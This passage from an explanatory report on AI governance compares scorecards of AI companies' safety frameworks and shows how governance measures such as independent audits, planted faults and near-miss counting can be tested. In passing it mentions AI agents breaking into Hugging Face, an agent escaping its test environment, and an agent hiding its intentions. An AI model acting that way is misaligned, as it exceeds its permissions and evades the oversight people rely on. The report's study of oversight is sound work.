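OpenAI scored 90% for stating that a committee of directors can review management's decisions and that the board can reverse them. Naver scored the same for stating that its board or risk committee makes the final decision. The scores measure only whether a company has adopted such a process, so Naver would have scored 90% even if its committee had never met. Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models is evidence that OpenAI's committee also operates, but it could not affect the score.

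Anthropic's score of 25% on this item is based on a May 2025 policy, under which the whole board received safety reports. The board now has a safety and risk committee. Raising the score to 90% would add only 1.6 points to Anthropic's total, because the item is worth 2.5% of it.

A company with good practices can also get a low mark, for example if it has excellent internal auditors but does not mention them in its framework. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to make such commitments in public. That is reasonable, but a low mark is still a criticism of the document and not necessarily of the company.

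### Grading what companies disclose and do

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani graded 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept eight promises to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

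OpenAI scored 83% on its promises to the White House and 33% from SaferAI in the same year. The two scores are compatible because the promises were broad, while SaferAI compared companies with nuclear plants and airlines. The zeros for security also call for some caution, since a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its models, though it could still publish an outside auditor's opinion of those defences.

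The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used published documents, news reports, test results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give the index's 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

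| Company | Score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm. Such a trial might take two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare how far each gets in planning an attack.

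Two of the indicators are odd. One rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Rewarding survey answers is sensible, but a company can reasonably reject the institute's preferred policy and still be careful with its models.

### How far to trust the marks

A good grading system gives similar results when different people use it. At SaferAI, one researcher marked three of the groups of criteria and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This makes the marks more consistent, but it doesn't show how much independent graders would have disagreed. SaferAI publishes its reasons and the passages it relied on, so a reader can check any mark.

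The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its experts agreed. Small disagreements can affect a company's letter grade. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index lists its grade as a C in the table but as a C+ in one place in the text. If all seven experts had graded one area and one of them had given OpenAI a B there instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, roughly enough for a C+.

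Agreement between the two projects is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest of its own, having helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Scorers who consult different documents can rank the same companies in opposite orders. SaferAI gave xAI 75% and OpenAI 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because xAI promised in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The institute, which also looked at company policies and past behaviour, gave xAI an F for governance and OpenAI a C. It noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy.

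The weights also affect the scores. SaferAI gives each of its four groups 25%, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Someone who thinks governance promises are easy to make might give them only 10% and each of the other groups 30%.

| | Identifying risks | Setting limits | Reducing risks | Governance | Equal weights | Governance at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
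| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 32.9 |

For Anthropic, the new total is 0.3 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.1 × 49 = 31.3. OpenAI now leads, although neither company's framework has changed. With the other three groups weighted equally, the order switches once governance counts for less than about 19%. There is no correct weight, so it makes little sense to say that either company is ahead. Anthropic stays ahead of Cohere whatever the weights, because it scored higher in all four groups.

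Companies can also write their frameworks to fit the scoring criteria. SaferAI publishes its criteria along with suggestions for each company, so a company could raise its mark considerably by copying the best sentences from its rivals' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers held the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. Some of those companies may be better at the task, while others may find it easy to promise strict controls on dangerous models because they are not close to building any.

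Companies can also simply fail to do what they promised. xAI said it would share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report.

### Frameworks before and after the laws

The laws have clearly changed what some companies write. When SaferAI rated OpenAI's framework in October 2025, only Google DeepMind covered all the main risk areas, including manipulation. OpenAI then defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework covers the four risks named in the EU code, including manipulation, and uses SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This match is hard to explain except by the laws.

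Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues instead scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. A legal duty to publish can therefore produce an extra document that is less comprehensive than the company's existing policy.

Other changes made the frameworks worse. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. The later versions date from August and September 2025, when the EU code was already public and SB 53 was about to become law.

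- xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, and dropped this. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and now wrote that it "may" do so.
- Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous speed-up. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and now referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

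Google DeepMind also extended its framework to manipulation and misaligned models, so the new version covered more risks in vaguer terms. Either fear of liability or competition would explain this pattern. The new version lets Google DeepMind justify a release by its marginal risk compared with competitors' models, which has more to do with competition than with regulation. Neither company explained its changes, and two companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

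Competition better explains the retreat from promises to pause. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

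There is much less evidence that the laws have changed conduct. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect, though the EU could not yet impose fines. The law may have prevented other incidents or made companies quicker to disclose them, but one summer is too little evidence to tell. Missing safety reports would be easier to study. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, so researchers could compare how many such models came out without one before and after January 2026.

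### Why grade them at all

Grading safety frameworks takes few resources, and it catches changes that companies would prefer not to publicize. Few people would have noticed xAI's switch to "may" if researchers had not compared the two versions line by line. Investors, journalists and regulators do not have time to read a dozen frameworks, and without grades they might rely on the companies' own summaries.

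The low marks are more useful than the high ones. A zero usually means the company has made no public promise, and a set of zeros adds up to zero however the criteria are weighted. A high mark doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. Missing promises matter more under SB 53, because the attorney general can enforce only the commitments a company has made.

The individual marks also give auditors and regulators a list of things to ask for. In October 2025 no company had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A year later Anthropic gave METR's staff most of that freedom. SaferAI's marks may not have influenced that decision, but they had shown that this promise was missing, and auditors and regulators could still ask the other 11 companies for one as strong as Anthropic's.

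## How to test whether a governance measure works

Scores for safety frameworks cover what companies promise. Companies and regulators could also test whether a governance measure makes people safer, as economists have already done for pollution auditors in India.

### From a committee to less harm

A committee prevents harm only if it sees the test results and notices what is wrong, management acts on its objection, and the fix works.

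Suppose 20 of a company's next 100 releases have a serious fault. The committee sees the results for 80% of the faulty releases, notices the fault in half of those, and persuades management to fix it three times out of four. If 80% of the fixes succeed, the committee will prevent about five of the 20 faults (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.24). So a committee that does fairly well at every step still lets most faults through, and a company that only counts meetings won't know which step to improve.

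Each of the four levels, from adoption to outcome effect, needs its own indicator, and people can game all of them.

| Level | Indicator | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A board resolution names the members and gives them power to hold a release | Define "release" so narrowly that few launches count |
| Operation | Share of releases for which members had the test results a week before the decision | Send 400 pages and leave the worst result in an appendix |
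| Decision effect | Number of releases that management changed or delayed because of the committee | Propose a launch date that is too early, then let the committee "delay" it to the real one |
| Outcome effect | Serious faults found per 100 releases | Search less carefully, or reclassify faults as minor |

The Indian experiment tested how much it matters whether data collectors are independent of the people their figures would embarrass.

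### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The written rules included strong safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

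Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for some factories. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
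- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees against 35,000 for the least accurate.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to raise suspicion.

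Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports this as a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

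The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but it did so, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of these penalties.

This evidence is unusually strong because the study randomised the measure and tracked its effect on outcomes. The size of the fall in pollution is less certain. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They also introduced the reform's four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. A tentative estimate puts the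 reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice in the matching. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. But those rules leave payment to later guidelines and still list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, so the national system may keep some of the ties between auditor and client that the experiment removed.

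### What carries over to AI auditors

AI developers mostly choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which proposes a system of outside AI audits, recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. A regulator could also copy the other Gujarat reforms by charging developers a levy, paying auditors a flat fee and having a second team repeat a fifth of their tests.

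The repeated tests are the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineer can test the same chimney again and compare both readings with a legal limit. If two teams disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, there may be no accepted measurement to settle it, and a bonus for matching the second team could reward auditors for guessing its opinion. Repetition works better for narrow questions, such as whether staff reviewed an alert within 24 hours.

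Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the pool of technical experts is small and that the usual independence rules may need adjusting. If only three firms are qualified and two have worked for the developer, only one unconflicted firm remains. Auditors need time to learn how a complicated company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such settings.

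Using AI systems as auditors would ease the shortage of auditors but might make audits less reliable. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose a company's own AI checker and an AI auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults will get past both, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will.

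Finally, the factories cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off power or water at about one in ten factories. More truthful reports about AI developers may change little if nobody acts on them.

Hiring software would be a better place to start testing governance measures than frontier models. A regulator can recalculate an impact ratio from the same data, and New York has enough employers for a trial that randomly assigns auditors to some and not others.

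### Planted faults

A company can measure how well its reviewers find problems by planting faults in copies of the documents they check. The faults might include a missing approval, a test result copied from an older model or a safeguard with no named owner. Someone outside the review team plants the faults, keeps a sealed list of them and removes them all before anyone relies on the documents.

If reviewers find 24 of 30 planted faults, their detection rate is 80%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. An increase to 27 faults found the following year could easily be luck. With 120 faults and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 72% to 87%.

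The test also needs some documents with nothing wrong in them. Otherwise, reviewers who object to everything would get a perfect score.

Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers by planting errors in papers. In one test, a journal invited 607 reviewers to examine papers that each contained nine major errors, and they found 2.6 on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one error or none. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled randomised trials and found that training had not improved reviewers' reports. A company that trains its reviewers should therefore test them again afterwards.

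Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Someone had to think of each planted fault, so reviewers may well think of it too. Planted faults also tend to be clear-cut, whereas a real one may consist of two decisions that are reasonable separately but dangerous together. The people who made the system have also already missed any real fault that remains. Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual.

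Medical reviewers found about 30% of planted errors but only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in another set of trials (*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*). This is weak evidence that planted errors are easier to find, because the reviewers and the kinds of error differed. A company can make its own test more realistic by planting copies of faults that earlier reviews missed. Even then, if its reviewers find 80% of the planted faults, it should treat that figure as an optimistic estimate of the share of real faults they find.

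### Twenty years without an incident

Planting faults can show whether reviewers catch them, but not how often disasters happen. Suppose five developers each go four years without a serious incident (20 company-years). Even if each developer had a 14% chance of an incident every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the upper 95% limit on an event's rate after *n* trials without one is about 3 divided by *n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) For 20 company-years without an event, the limit is 3/20, or 15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples above 30. At 20, the estimate is about one percentage point too high, which hardly matters here.

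If five developers go a combined 20 company-years without a catastrophe, the yearly rate per company could still be as high as about 15%, which is alarming for an event this severe. All five would need to go 60 years without one to bring that limit down to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but the models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2022.

### Counting near misses

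Companies can learn more from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when an agent escapes its test environment and an engineer stops it in time. Most companies learn of these from staff, who may not report them if they expect to be blamed.

Suppose a company has 40 near misses in one year and staff report 8 of them. It then promises not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The next year there are 30 near misses and staff report 18. The company has become safer, but reports have more than doubled, so a director who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that it had become less safe. Drug regulators face the same problem. Their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

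The company can estimate the share of near misses that staff report by having auditors search a random sample of system logs. In the first year, the auditors find 25 near misses, of which staff had reported five, or 20%. Staff filed eight reports in total that year, and dividing eight by 0.2 gives an estimate of 40 near misses. In the second year, the auditors search just as hard and find 20, of which staff had reported 12, or 60%. Dividing that year's 18 reports by 0.6 gives an estimate of 30. Real numbers would be less tidy, and the method fails for events that leave no trace in the logs, but it is still much better than counting reports.

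Every team should also have to send in a report when it has nothing to declare. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's people report that they had no burglaries, that is much better news than if 10% report this and the rest don't respond.

Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as disasters. A company could halve the number of agents that accidentally escape from tests and still learn little about an agent that hides its intentions.

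### Comparisons a company or regulator can make

The easiest way to find out whether a measure caused an improvement is to introduce it in stages and choose at random which business units go first. Few companies can train enough reviewers for every unit at once, so some units have to wait anyway. Officials in Surat introduced a market in pollution permits this way, randomly selecting half of 344 factories for the first phase. J-PAL reports that those factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the rest.

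However, the groups can affect each other. In the Gujarat audit experiment, there was tentative evidence that auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. When the comparison group also improves, a measure looks less effective than it is. Companies can reduce this problem by drawing lots for whole departments instead of individual teams that share staff.

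Some measures apply only above a threshold. If a company reviews every system with a risk score of 60 or more, it can compare systems that scored 60 to 64 with those that scored 55 to 59. The comparison fails if teams adjust their scores to avoid the review. A cluster of systems at 59 would be a warning sign, like the Gujarat auditors' readings just under the limit. A regulator could make the same comparison around a legal threshold, but hardly any AI developers have revenue close to the $500 million in California's law.

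Regulators can also choose at random whom to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence only moderate, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been eligible for random selection and had to construct a comparison group. A regulator can avoid this weakness by keeping the list of workplaces from which it selects.

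Random inspections take inspectors to places that are probably fine. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some Indian plants by assigning extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Inspectors of AI companies should therefore spend most of their time where they expect problems and keep a small random sample to measure how common they are.

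Whatever comparison the company uses, it should write down beforehand what result would count as failure and give the document to someone outside the company. Otherwise, managers who like the measure can search the results for something that improved. Filing the plan is not enough, because someone also has to compare it with the final report. *Randomly auditing research labs* cites a check of 67 medical trials in leading journals, 58 of which reported different outcomes from those in their plans.

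### A plan for a pre-release review

Imagine a software company with 40 teams, each releasing about ten AI features every six months. The company wants to test a review in which two employees from outside the team spend two days checking a feature's safety tests and safeguards. The reviewers can delay the release until the team fixes any problems they find. Features that could cause severe harm get the review immediately and stay out of the trial.

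From July to December, the company only measures how often releases have serious faults. A month after each release, internal auditors spend two hours checking it against a fixed list of such faults, such as a skipped safety test. They find at least one fault in 30% of releases. The company then pairs teams with similar records and tosses a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the review from January and which waits. The auditors keep checking every release, without knowing whether its team has the review.

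Before the coin tosses, the company gives its outside assessor a plan with these indicators:

| Level | What the company measures | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The release procedure names the reviewers and lets them hold a release | In force for all 20 teams on 1 January |
| Operation | Reviews finished before launch, according to the release system's time stamps | At least 90% |
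| Operation | Planted faults that reviewers find | At least 24 of 30 |
| Decision effect | Releases changed because of a problem that was not on the team's own list, sealed before the review | At least 10% |
| Outcome effect | Releases with a serious fault a month later | Fewer than among the waiting teams, with a 95% interval that excludes zero |

The sealed list prevents reviewers from taking credit for repairs that the team had already planned.

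Under the plan, the company drops the review after six months if the share of faulty releases is less than 5 percentage points lower among the reviewed teams than among the others. It keeps the review if the outcome meets the requirement in the table. If the result is in between, the trial runs for another six months, and the company then keeps the review only if the interval for the whole year excludes zero.

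If the reviewers miss either operation target, the company may fix the problem and restart the trial once. A second miss ends the review, because otherwise its supporters could always say nobody had tried it properly. If the review meets the outcome target but rarely changes a release, the company keeps it and investigates why. Teams may be preparing more carefully because they expect a review.

Suppose the auditors find serious faults in 60 of the waiting teams' 200 releases (30%) and 36 of the reviewed teams' 200 (18%), a difference of 12 percentage points. Releases by the same team tend to resemble each other, and a modest allowance for that gives a confidence interval of about 2 to 22 points. The company keeps the review. It has spent 800 working days to avoid about 24 faulty releases, or about 33 days for each. The plan should have stated the most days the company was willing to spend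 to avoid one.

A trial of this size has roughly an 85% chance of detecting a review that halves the number of faulty releases. It would probably miss a review that prevents only a sixth of them, so the company might drop it even though it does some good. If a benefit that small would be worth having, the company needs a longer trial.

A frontier developer that releases three major models a year has too few to randomise in this way. It could run the trial on its smaller products and internal tools, and use planted faults and sealed lists for the major models. These two methods would show whether reviewers notice problems and whether managers act on them, but not how many disasters the review prevents.
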